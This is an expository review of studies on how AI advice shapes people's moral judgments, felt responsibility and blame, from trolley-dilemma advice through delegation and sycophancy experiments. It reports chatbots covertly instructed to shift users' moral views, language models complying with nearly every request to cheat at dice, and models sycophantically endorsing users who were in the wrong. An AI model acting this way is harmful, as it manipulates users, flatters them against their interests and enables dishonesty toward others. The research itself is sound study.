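ChatGPT's advice may have influenced people because it gave them good reasons. The same three researchers tested this explanation in May 2023 and reported the results in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They used only the bridge version and reused two of ChatGPT's old answers, one for the sacrifice and one against. For half the participants, they removed the argument and left only the verdict. They again attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser, which made eight conditions, and analyzed responses from 1,269 people who passed the comprehension questions.

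| Source and form of advice | Approved the sacrifice when advised for it | Approved when advised against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Removing the argument did not weaken the advice. The gap was slightly wider without it for both sources, although differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

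The researchers also conclude that ChatGPT had about as much influence as the moral adviser. This is roughly right, but perhaps slightly overstates ChatGPT's influence. Its advice made less difference than the moral adviser's with an argument (43 points against 57), without one (54 against 59), and in the bridge version of the earlier experiment (38 against 55). If people give moral advice less weight because it comes from a chatbot, the effect is small.

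#### Advice as a way out

The researchers reason that if neither the argument nor the adviser's standing explains why people follow the advice, the explanation must lie in the task. A moral dilemma is unpleasant because every option is bad. Advice offers an easy way out, and people take it whether or not it comes with reasons. Afterwards they look for a reason to justify following it.

Their evidence for the second step comes from ratings that participants gave on scales from 0 to 6 after judging the dilemma. Participants who had followed advice with an argument rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the moral adviser's (2.79 against 3.19), but they rated the advice itself as more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79), although the text was identical. Verdicts without arguments produced the same pattern. The researchers infer that people who couldn't tell themselves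 they had followed an authority told themselves they had followed a good argument.

This is a clever explanation of an odd result, and it fits what Sliwa said about Susan, who asks her mother about every hard decision to avoid responsibility. But the experiment is far from ruling out other explanations.

No participants judged the dilemma without advice, so the experiment measures the difference between those advised to push the stranger and those advised not to, but not how far either group's judgments moved. The advice in favor probably had the larger effect, since most people in other studies reject pushing the stranger, but that is a guess based on different samples.

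The design also couldn't test two predictions of the escape explanation. If people accept advice to escape a painful choice, they should follow it more on hard questions than on easy ones and feel some relief afterwards. But everyone faced the same hard question, and the researchers report no measure of distress or relief. Participants earned $1.25 for about five minutes' work, and the bridge dilemma was hypothetical, so some may have felt no discomfort and may simply have taken the advice as a hint about the expected answer.

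The finding that arguments had no effect may also be specific to this dilemma. Most adults can come up with the argument for pushing the stranger, that five lives are more than one, and the argument against it, that pushing him means killing him. In the expense case, the employee could learn something new from an argument, such as who ends up paying for the padded claims.

People may have rated ChatGPT's plausibility against low expectations. In May 2023 a chatbot that produced a sensible paragraph about ethics was still a novelty, and "plausible" may have meant "plausible for a chatbot". The researchers dismiss the idea that people followed ChatGPT because they happened to find it more plausible, because random assignment should have evened out such differences. But people could still have applied different standards to different sources.

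Excluding people who failed the comprehension questions probably made the advice's effect look larger than it was, because people persuaded by the advice are presumably more likely to remember it. But people who ask an assistant their own question usually read the answer, so the attentive participants may better represent real users.

The journal version, *Justification optional*, is more careful and says only that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape" from a dilemma. Wolff's (2026) four-study dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, examines the related idea that advice, whether from a human or an AI, acts as a mental shortcut in moral decisions. People may follow advice to avoid effort or to avoid distress, and the trolley experiments can't distinguish between the two. The practical worry is similar in both cases, because a person who wants the question to go away will not examine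 the answer closely.

### Conversations and what remains two weeks later

Consulting an assistant is quite different from reading one paragraph about a trolley, because an assistant can respond to what the user says. Two experiments from 2026 used live conversations and included a follow-up with participants two weeks later.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, invited 53 people to a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read about eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the acts, they spent five minutes discussing what they had read with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above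 5, and for severity if the rating was below 5. After the other four, participants chatted about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later, among the 47 people who came back. When it argued for severity, which happened for only 26 of them, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues infer that people were unaware of the influence, though they didn't ask participants about it directly.

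The data do not establish the researchers' claim that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, because the further movement was well within chance in both directions. A more awkward problem is that the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people rate a second time. When the researchers checked for this, ratings that nobody had tried to change did not shift over five minutes, so the immediate effect looks real. Over two weeks, however, the high ratings in the comparison condition fell without any persuasion, so some of the apparently lasting leniency could have happened without the chatbot.

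The change in moral ratings hardly carried over to punishment. Participants also rated how severely each wrongdoer should suffer for the act, and the overall effect on those ratings was small at first and gone two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for severity, punishment ratings were higher at the follow-up but not straight after the conversation, which is hard to interpret with so few participants. The chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, which may explain the weak effect on punishment. Still, changing people's moral opinions may not change what they want done. For example, an employee could decide that padding expenses is less wrong than they had thought and still want the colleague who did it dismissed.

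#### Chatbots with a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbot advisers from GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, holding that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do, and the other as a utilitarian, holding that the right act is the one with the best overall results. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

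The researchers scored the two moral tendencies separately. In half the dilemmas, as in the bridge problem, breaking a moral rule leads to a better outcome. The other half describe similar harms that do too little good to be worth it, so they are wrong under both theories. Suppose someone rejects the harm in 50% of the first kind and 90% of the second. In the standard method, the utilitarian score is the second rate minus the first, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The deontological score is the first rate divided by one minus the utilitarian score, or 0.5/0.6, about 0.83. Unlike a simple count of approvals, separate scores can show whether a person has come to care more about rules or just less about outcomes.

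Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and barely changed the other. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 but were still substantial.

Unlike the trolley experiments, the second experiment, with 274 Americans, included a group who judged the dilemmas without any advice. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on the deontological scale, and those who talked to the utilitarian one scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on the utilitarian scale. This is much better evidence than the trolley experiments provide that AI advice changes people's moral judgments.

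Lyu and colleagues believe that participants internalized the chatbots' principles. They may be right, but the final test in the first experiment used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier decisions and stayed consistent. The two-week delay makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Teng and colleagues also reused their scenarios. Hills cares about the ability to apply a reason to a new case, such as going from padded taxi fares to rounded-up mileage, and neither follow-up shows that ability.

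The second experiment ended with a list of 11 imaginary policy proposals, the closest thing to a new case. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and people with higher scores were less willing to vote for any of the proposals, which ranged from abortion freedom and firearm restrictions to the death penalty. The researchers had predicted this. They argue that endorsing a new policy can feel like a moral risk to someone with strong moral rules, whereas keeping the existing one avoids direct responsibility for any wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, the experiment can show that the chatbot changed their scores. But the link between scores and votes is only a correlation, and it could reflect other differences between people who care about rules and people who don't.

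Both experiments used chatbots instructed to push users' judgments in a particular direction, either for five minutes at a time or across 20 consecutive dilemmas. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, so its effect on users is probably smaller and less uniform. Neither experiment included a human conversation partner, so a persuasive friend might have had just as large an effect.

### When later advice disagrees

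A study of American military cadets suggests that such changes can be easy to undo. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 cadets spend three months of a military studies course working with an assistant that gathered intelligence and assessed threats in simulated missions. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about a war, with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would kill about 6 million people, the reverse would kill about 4 million, and the three compromises fell in between.

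After the cadets had chosen, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimize total deaths. Thirty of the 62 changed their answer, and the proportion was almost the same with a robot assistant (49%) as with a human one (48%). The same assistant then recommended the opposite, minimizing civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original choice.

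Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after briefly going along with an adviser. But obeying the second recommendation would have produced much the same result, because it pointed toward what most cadets had preferred at the start. About a third of all the cadets finished with an answer more protective of civilians than their original one. This favors obedience, because a rebound would have taken them back to their original answer but not past it. A group that received no second recommendation, or received the two in the opposite order, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

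In their written explanations, however, many cadets said that they had chosen the option with the fewest deaths, or that soldiers sign up for risk and civilians don't. No more than 8% said anything like "I was just following the adviser". Some objected to the source of the advice, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Familiarity with the human assistant didn't guarantee respect either, as one cadet called him an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was.

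These results are compatible with those of the conversation experiments. The cadets heard a rehearsed case for the other side within minutes, whereas the people whose views lasted two weeks had not, as far as anyone knows, heard one. A judgment taken from an AI adviser may last only until somebody challenges it, so much may depend on whether the user also talks to a partner or a colleague. The cadets were about 19 on average, had some training in ethics, and answered a single dilemma, so any conclusions from their results should be tentative.

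### Trust and perceived quality

Many people say they don't want moral advice from a machine. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarizes research by Myers and Everett, who found that people expect AI to give utilitarian advice and trust it less when it does. However, people's stated trust may have little effect on whether the advice influences them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to shift their judgments toward the AI's advice.

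Stated trust also depends on whether people have seen the advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters after showing it one of Appiah's replies so that the style would match. All the letters were published after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned Appiah's answers.

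In a pilot study, 187 people, including business students, members of the public and a panel of academics and clergy, judged the answers without knowing who had written them. On average they found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to pick one answer, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among the public, at 59.6%. The expert panel chose GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time, but the panel was too small for that to mean much.

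The main experiment randomly divided 642 people into three groups. Of those who saw only the letters, 72.6% would rather get advice from a human expert than from an AI such as ChatGPT. In the group that read both answers and knew who wrote each, 53.2% preferred the human's answer, compared with 46.3% in the group that read both without knowing.

The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may partly reflect people overcoming a prejudice once they see the quality of the advice, but the researchers also changed the question. The first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the others said which of two texts was more useful to the letter writer. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still want a human to advise them, perhaps because a human can care what happens next. The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner because only the labels differed, and it suggests that knowing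 the source lowered GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

None of this shows that the advice was good, because participants judged only how useful an answer seemed for somebody else's problem, and nobody acted on it. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Such an average will please most readers and often be sensible, but it will also repeat whatever most people currently get wrong. Terwiesch has stopped reading the column because knowing that he could ask ChatGPT instead has taken the fun out of it.

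### From changed judgments to responsibility

If advice changes a person's judgment, the assistant made a difference, which settles the first of the four questions about the expense case. But the change doesn't show whether the person outsourced the judgment. Someone whose rating drops by a point after five minutes of discussion may have copied the chatbot's conclusion or learned to consider a manager's motives, and the rating would look the same either way. The trolley experiments make copying seem more likely, because adding arguments to the advice did not increase its effect. The cadets' explanations suggest that they weighed the advice, but people can also find reasons for a conclusion after copying it.

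The trolley, conversation and cadet experiments did not measure how responsible participants felt, and the indirect evidence from them conflicts. If people take advice to escape a dilemma, they should feel afterwards that the adviser shares the responsibility. But most participants in the first trolley experiment thought they would have reached the same judgment alone, and hardly any of the cadets said they were just following advice. People who regard a judgment as their own have no reason to blame it on anyone else. They might be more inclined to blame the adviser when they have something to feel guilty about, such as earning money by lying, than when they judge an imaginary trolley case.

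AI advice can therefore change what people think is right without reducing their sense of responsibility. The employee could report the colleague, feel fully responsible, and never suspect that the assistant would have advised against reporting if the question had begun differently.

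## Experiments with real stakes: conduct and felt responsibility

When people can earn money by lying, or by taking a larger share at a stranger's expense, advice may both encourage them to do so and let them blame the adviser. Experiments with such stakes can show whether people behave worse after advice. Researchers have to measure separately whether people also feel less responsible, and in some of the best-known studies they either didn't measure this or couldn't interpret the results.

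### Advice to lie for money

The die-roll experiment that Leib and colleagues published in 2023 is the most direct test of advice. Its 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reporting a one earned £0.50, a two £1, and so on up to £3 for a six, though the researchers paid only a randomly chosen tenth of participants. Nobody could tell whether a particular participant had lied, but a fair die averages 3.5, so a large group that reports a clearly higher average includes liars.

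The researchers first recruited other people to write the advice. Some writers could win a £3 bonus if their reader reported honestly, and others could win it if their reader reported a six. The researchers then trained GPT-J, a small open-source language model, on these texts so that it could write both kinds of advice.

Honest reports would have averaged 3.5, and people who read no advice reported 3.99 on average. Among participants who did not know the source, advice to lie raised the average by 15%, to 4.60 when the AI had written it and 4.59 when a person had. The AI's advice to lie therefore more than doubled the excess over honest reporting, from 0.49 to 1.10. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect from either source. Telling participants that the adviser was an AI made no difference. *Replication Report*, which reran the analysis on the original data, confirms the main results.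 That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it doesn't show that a new group of people would behave the same way.

The results fit the idea that people use advice as an excuse, because participants had a selfish reason to welcome advice to lie and none to welcome advice to be honest. If they did use it as an excuse, we would expect them to place much of the responsibility on the adviser. On average they kept most of it themselves, but their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 37 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That much variation is possible only if some participants put most of the responsibility on the adviser.

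However, those participants did not report higher rolls than the rest once the analysis controlled for people's views about lying. People reported higher rolls the more justifiable and common they thought it was to inflate one. Both ratings were higher after advice to lie than after advice to be honest, so the advice may have worked mainly by making lying look normal. Leib and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because participants answered the questions after reporting their rolls and may have adjusted their views to fit what they had done.

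The guilt ratings in Leib and colleagues' appendix don't settle the matter either. On a scale from 0 to 100, guilt averaged 8.2 without advice and 11.2 after advice to lie, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Advice to lie clearly didn't make people feel innocent, but the average combines how many people lied with how guilty each liar felt. The excess in the reports more than doubled while guilt rose by about a third, so the advice may still have made people feel less guilty about each lie.

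Oddly, guilt was lowest, at 4.1, among people advised to be honest, even though their reports were no lower than those of people who got no advice. Perhaps reading a paragraph in praise of honesty made some of them feel more honest than they were.

### Instructions that leave room for excuses

Researchers can identify individual liars if they show the die rolls on a screen. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, did this with 597 Americans. Each participant saw ten rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

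| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly inflated or a fully inflated set of examples | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

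In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. People avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. Participants who write "if the roll is 1, report 6" spell out the lie, while those who turn a dial towards profit can think of the false reports as the program's way of reaching a legitimate goal.

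Deniability can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, which leave hardly any room for denial. The researchers had not expected this. Their count treated any dial setting short of full accuracy as dishonest, but the main findings held when they measured the size of the inflation instead. The dial results also held when they changed the dial's labels.

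Later experiments by the same team are closer to how people use AI assistants, because participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. In the dice task, participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share when participants set explicit rules. They asked for no more cheating from a language model than from a human helper. But in a version about declaring taxable income, they wanted the machine to declare 83% of the income and the human 85%.

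The human and AI helpers differed far more. When participants asked them to cheat as much as possible at dice, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, while about half of the human helpers refused, even though they would have earned money by obeying. Newer models may refuse more often. But someone who gives a dishonest task to a program that complies loses the check that a reluctant colleague would have provided.

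None of this transfers directly to advice, because a person who takes advice still has to act. The die-roll adviser also explicitly encouraged lying. The two situations are closest when the employee asks the assistant to "make the strongest case" against the colleague and sends the result without reading it.

The experiments also provide little evidence of how responsible the delegators felt. Köbis and colleagues asked participants at the end how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear interpretation of the results. A fall in honesty would be expected if people felt less responsible, but they may equally have cheated while fully aware that it was their own doing.

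*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* connects conduct and responsibility a little more closely. Participants decided how much money to transfer to a recipient and could involve ChatGPT. Those who involved it gave significantly less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Because participants made this choice themselves, the two groups differed from the start. Surprisingly, people with a prosocial outlook involved the AI more often than self-interested people did. This makes sense if people use the AI as an excuse, since those who are comfortable being selfish don't need one.

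### Sharing a decision with a computer

Unlike the die-roll experiment, the one in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) had a baseline for felt responsibility. It had 399 participants at the University of Jena, some of whom decided alone whether to take €12 and leave a stranger €2, or to take €10 and leave the stranger €10.

Others made this decision in pairs. Both members received the €12 or €10, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer made one of the two choices. It picked each option as often as people had in an earlier session, and participants knew this. Another participant, who had no say, received the share of the decision-maker the computer replaced.

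Before learning the outcome, the decision-makers rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone scored 14 points higher than those who shared the decision with a person. Those who shared it with a computer scored about 2 points lower than those with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with a computer partner therefore scored about 16 points lower than people who decided alone, although the researchers' hypotheses didn't include that comparison.

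Guilt and conduct changed much less than felt responsibility. People who decided alone expected to feel 5 points guiltier about the selfish split than people with a human partner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selfish choices were somewhat more common in pairs, but not significantly so. People can apparently feel less responsible for an outcome without feeling much less guilty about it or behaving much worse.

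This work can easily be cited for opposite conclusions. In a conference abstract, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". The abstract of the 2019 journal version, which has the same title, reports no treatment effect on perceived responsibility. This means that it made no difference whether the partner was a machine or a human, but a reader could take it to mean that sharing a decision has no effect at all.

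In the 2018 figures, participants with a computer partner felt much more responsible (by 19 points) for what the other human decision-maker received than participants with a human partner did. This is unsurprising, because the other person had no say when the partner was a computer. Sharing the decision lowered felt responsibility for the outcome as a whole, and the type of partner made no detectable difference.

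Sharing a vote still differs from taking advice. Either partner could block the selfish split, so a participant who voted for it only partly controlled whether it happened, and was arguably right to feel less than fully responsible. The employee's assistant can't block anything, so if people's sense of responsibility follows their actual control, advice should lower it less than a shared vote does.

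### Measuring agency without asking about it

People who are asked how responsible they feel may give the answer they think the researcher wants, and the question itself may change the feeling (*Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*). Some researchers therefore measure the sense of agency (the experience of starting an action and controlling its outcome) with implicit tests that never mention it.

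The best-known test uses an effect called intentional binding. A participant presses a key, and a moment later a tone sounds. When people press the key voluntarily, they perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they really are. Researchers treat a stronger effect as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* describes an experiment in which the effect was stronger when people chose freely among four keys than when a person or a humanoid robot told them which one to press. The result shows that being told what to do can weaken people's feeling of having done it themselves, though obeying an instruction to press a harmless key is very different from weighing moral advice.

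The preprint of *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment in which military cadets played drone operators. They had to decide whether to attack, depending on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. AI behavior influenced their decisions. Their implicit sense of agency was higher in morally challenging situations, and they rated themselves less responsible while interacting with either of two AIs.

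The implicit and explicit results are compatible, though they seem to point in opposite directions. The implicit result concerns the kind of situation the cadets faced, while the explicit result concerns the involvement of an AI. The measures also capture different things, since a soldier can launch a strike deliberately, feel fully in control of it, and still believe that whoever recommended it shares the blame. The explicit rating is therefore more relevant to questions about moral responsibility, despite its weaknesses.

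The ratings are some of the better evidence that an AI's involvement can make people feel less responsible. But the attacks were simulated, and cadets, who are training for an institution with a strict chain of command, may be more used than most people to sharing responsibility for what they do.

### Choosing an adviser who can take the blame

In Sliwa's example, Susan's adviser is her mother, who can plausibly take the blame for a bad decision. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, examined whether experienced managers also consider whether an adviser can take the blame. The managers forecast sales after receiving advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI. The researchers also varied whether the adviser was "blamable", meaning that the manager's superiors respect the adviser, as they would not a trainee, so following the advice looks reasonable even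 if the forecast turns out badly.

Managers focused on accuracy unless they could share responsibility with the adviser, in which case they focused on sharing it. They preferred to share it with a human unless they saw the AI as socially competent, which the researchers measured by how easy the managers found it to interact with. The AI was a specialized forecasting tool. Today's assistants are much easier to talk to, so the exception could apply to many of them, although the researchers did not test this.

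The researchers inferred managers' wish to share responsibility from how much weight they gave the advice. But giving more weight to a respected adviser can simply be sensible, because respected advisers are usually more accurate. Even if the inference is right, managers who want protection from their superiors are worried about attributed responsibility, and may privately feel as responsible as ever.

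*Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) supports the same conclusion about preferences. Participants saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones, and this affected how much they preferred a human. When the researchers made it harder to pass on responsibility, this affected how responsible participants thought human advisers were, but not algorithmic ones.

Other findings are compatible with this, though they appear to contradict it. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, a paper from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments in which more than 400 managers considered whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when an algorithm had recommended using the information than when the human resources department had. This makes sense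 if managers think an algorithm can't be blamed, because more of the blame then falls on them.

*How Leaders’ Morality Influences Their Responsibility Perceptions When Relying on Algorithmic Advice* cites earlier research in which people who followed algorithmic advice took credit for successes and shifted blame for failures. This finding compares good outcomes with bad ones, so it doesn't rule out that people find a human more useful to blame than an algorithm.

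On this evidence, people who want to share responsibility tend to choose human advisers, and they turn to an AI when they think it can bear some of the responsibility. The die-roll participants are a partial exception, because they placed about as much responsibility on an AI as on a human. But they had not chosen their adviser and had no boss to explain themselves to, and it is hard to shift much blame onto an anonymous stranger who wrote one paragraph.

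### Advice that takes the user's side

People ask an assistant who was right in a quarrel far more often than whether to lie about a die. The greater danger in a quarrel is that the assistant will agree with whoever is asking, not that it will recommend something dishonest. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

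The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot was either critical or sycophantic, and the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

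Participants who received endorsement were more convinced that they had been in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the real ones. The 10% difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

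Neither a warmer tone nor the apparent source changed these effects. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, half the participants believed that a human had written the reply. They trusted it more and rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but it did not influence them more. A flattering friend might therefore do as much harm as a flattering chatbot on any one occasion, but the chatbot is available more often. Participants also preferred the sycophantic version, rating its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

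These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, without a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues had considered including one, but found that people often took neutral replies as endorsement. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people less willing to apologize and how much from criticism making them more willing. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and a chatbot that always criticizes would push some people to apologize for things they had every right to do. The main measure was what people said they were willing to do, so nobody knows how many actually apologized.

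Cheng and colleagues describe their result as a reduced willingness to take responsibility. That fairly describes people who don't apologize, but it differs from what Susan does when she blames her mother. Susan admits that the decision was bad and says that someone else made it. The participants who received endorsement came to think that they had less to be blamed for. Someone convinced that they were right to shout at their sister may still feel entirely responsible for shouting. The researchers offered an explanation for this conviction when they compared the replies. The sycophantic ones were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

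### When bad advice is enough to explain the result

In the die-roll experiment, people lied more after reading advice to lie, and in the sycophancy experiments, people were less willing to apologize after reading that they had been right. In both cases, it didn't matter whether they thought the advice came from an AI or a human, and both results could have occurred without anyone shifting responsibility to the adviser. The delegation experiments show that some ways of instructing a machine make dishonesty easier, but they don't establish how responsible the delegators felt.

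The evidence for lower felt responsibility comes from Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment with shared votes and from the cadets' ratings of themselves. But sharing a vote with a computer and taking part in a simulated drone strike are both quite different from asking an assistant about a colleague's expenses. The die-roll experiment was much closer to ordinary advice, but it had no baseline, so it can't show whether the advice lowered felt responsibility.

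The distinction affects what a developer could do about the problem. If the employee treats the colleague unfairly because the assistant gave bad advice, better advice would prevent it. If the employee feels that the assistant made the decision, better advice would not help and might strengthen that feeling, because it is easier to shift responsibility onto an adviser that is usually right.

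## Who gets blamed: scenario studies, punishment experiments and court cases

The colleague, the manager and perhaps a court will form their own views of who is to blame for the dismissal, however responsible the employee feels. Most research on these views uses invented cases, but in one experiment people could spend real money to punish real decision-makers.

### Paying to punish

In a 2025 experiment by Leib and colleagues, evaluators could pay to take points from people who had chosen selfishly or generously. Each decision-maker had either kept all 100 points or kept 60 and given 40 to a carbon-offset program. Each evaluator started with 70 points, and every 100 points were worth £4.

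If an evaluator spends 10 points to punish a decision-maker who kept everything, the decision-maker loses three times as much, dropping from 100 points (£4.00) to 70 (£2.80). The evaluator drops from 70 points (£2.80) to 60 (£2.40). The carbon-offset program still gets nothing, so the evaluator has paid 40p only to see selfishness punished. The evaluators knew in advance that the researchers would put one such decision into effect for a random tenth of them.

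Selfish people who had ignored advice to be generous received the most punishment, at 6.12 points on average, compared with 5.41 for those who had received no advice and 4.34 for those who had followed advice to be selfish. Selfish people without advice lost 65p on average. Those who had followed selfish advice lost 13p less, and those who had ignored generous advice lost about 9p more. Selfish people still ended up with more money than those who shared. After the average punishment, someone who kept everything on an adviser's recommendation had £3.48 left, while someone who shared without any advice had about £2.17.

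Leib and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, which says that people punish an act more when they think it came from the person than when they think outside pressure caused it. On this account, a selfish choice looks less like the chooser's own doing if they were persuaded to make it, and more deliberate if they ignored good advice.

Evaluators may also prefer people who do as they are told. They spent half a point less on punishing generous people who had followed advice than on punishing generous people who had defied it, even though neither group had any selfishness to excuse. But the gap was 1.78 points for selfish people, so this preference probably explains only part of the leniency.

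Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference to punishment, and any true difference is probably no more than about a third of a point.

Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the adviser). When someone had followed selfish advice, evaluators assigned 37.8 points to a human adviser and 35.7 to an AI, a statistically significant but very small difference. When someone had chosen selfishly against advice to be generous, evaluators still assigned the adviser about 16 points, although the adviser had apparently done nothing wrong.

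Across all the cases with advice, evaluators assigned 26.9 points to the adviser, almost the same as participants in the 2023 die-roll experiment assigned to their own advisers. The tasks were different, but the similarity doesn't suggest that people who take advice excuse themselves much more than others excuse them.

The evaluators could punish the decision-maker but not the adviser, so the equal punishments don't prove that people see human and AI advisers as equally blameworthy. The evaluators also knew only who or what had written the advice and which option it recommended. They never read it, and a very persuasive paragraph might have excused the decision-maker more. The offense was keeping an extra £1.60, which is much less serious than making someone lose a job.

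### Imagined teams at a bank

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem at first to have found the opposite, that an AI partner increases a person's responsibility. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, they described a two-member team that processes loan applications at a bank. One member is an employee, and the other is either a second employee or an AI system. An audit finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but nothing in the story indicates which member caused it.

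Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100. The table gives the average share they assigned to the person, either themselves or another employee.

| Whose share | The team's mistake | With a human teammate | With an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Discrimination (first study) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Another employee's | Falsified financial information | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Another employee's | Wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |
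| Own | Loans too large to repay | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Another employee's | Discrimination (fourth study) | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Own | Discrimination (fourth study) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher when the teammate was an AI. It made little difference whether the mistake ruined borrowers or just made another team work overtime.

In Nyilasy and colleagues' first study, people with an AI teammate still assigned it slightly more than half of the responsibility, though people with a human teammate assigned even more to theirs. The paper's description of participants as taking responsibility onto themselves is therefore a little generous. Answers also varied much more when the teammate was an AI, so the averages hide a lot of disagreement about how much blame a machine can bear.

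The proposed explanation is perceived autonomy. The human seems to have had a real choice because they could have questioned or overruled the AI's output, while the AI works within limits that other people set. Participants in the second study rated how much autonomy each teammate had. The human's share rose by 12.2 points on average, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of those points. In the fourth study, participants rated the teammate's mind, including whether it could tell right from wrong and make plans. They rated the AI's mind much lower, but this did not explain the shift in responsibility.

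The evidence that perceived autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it. Participants also rated it after they had divided the responsibility, so they may have picked ratings that justified their answer. A better test would describe one AI as free to approve loans and another as bound by strict rules.

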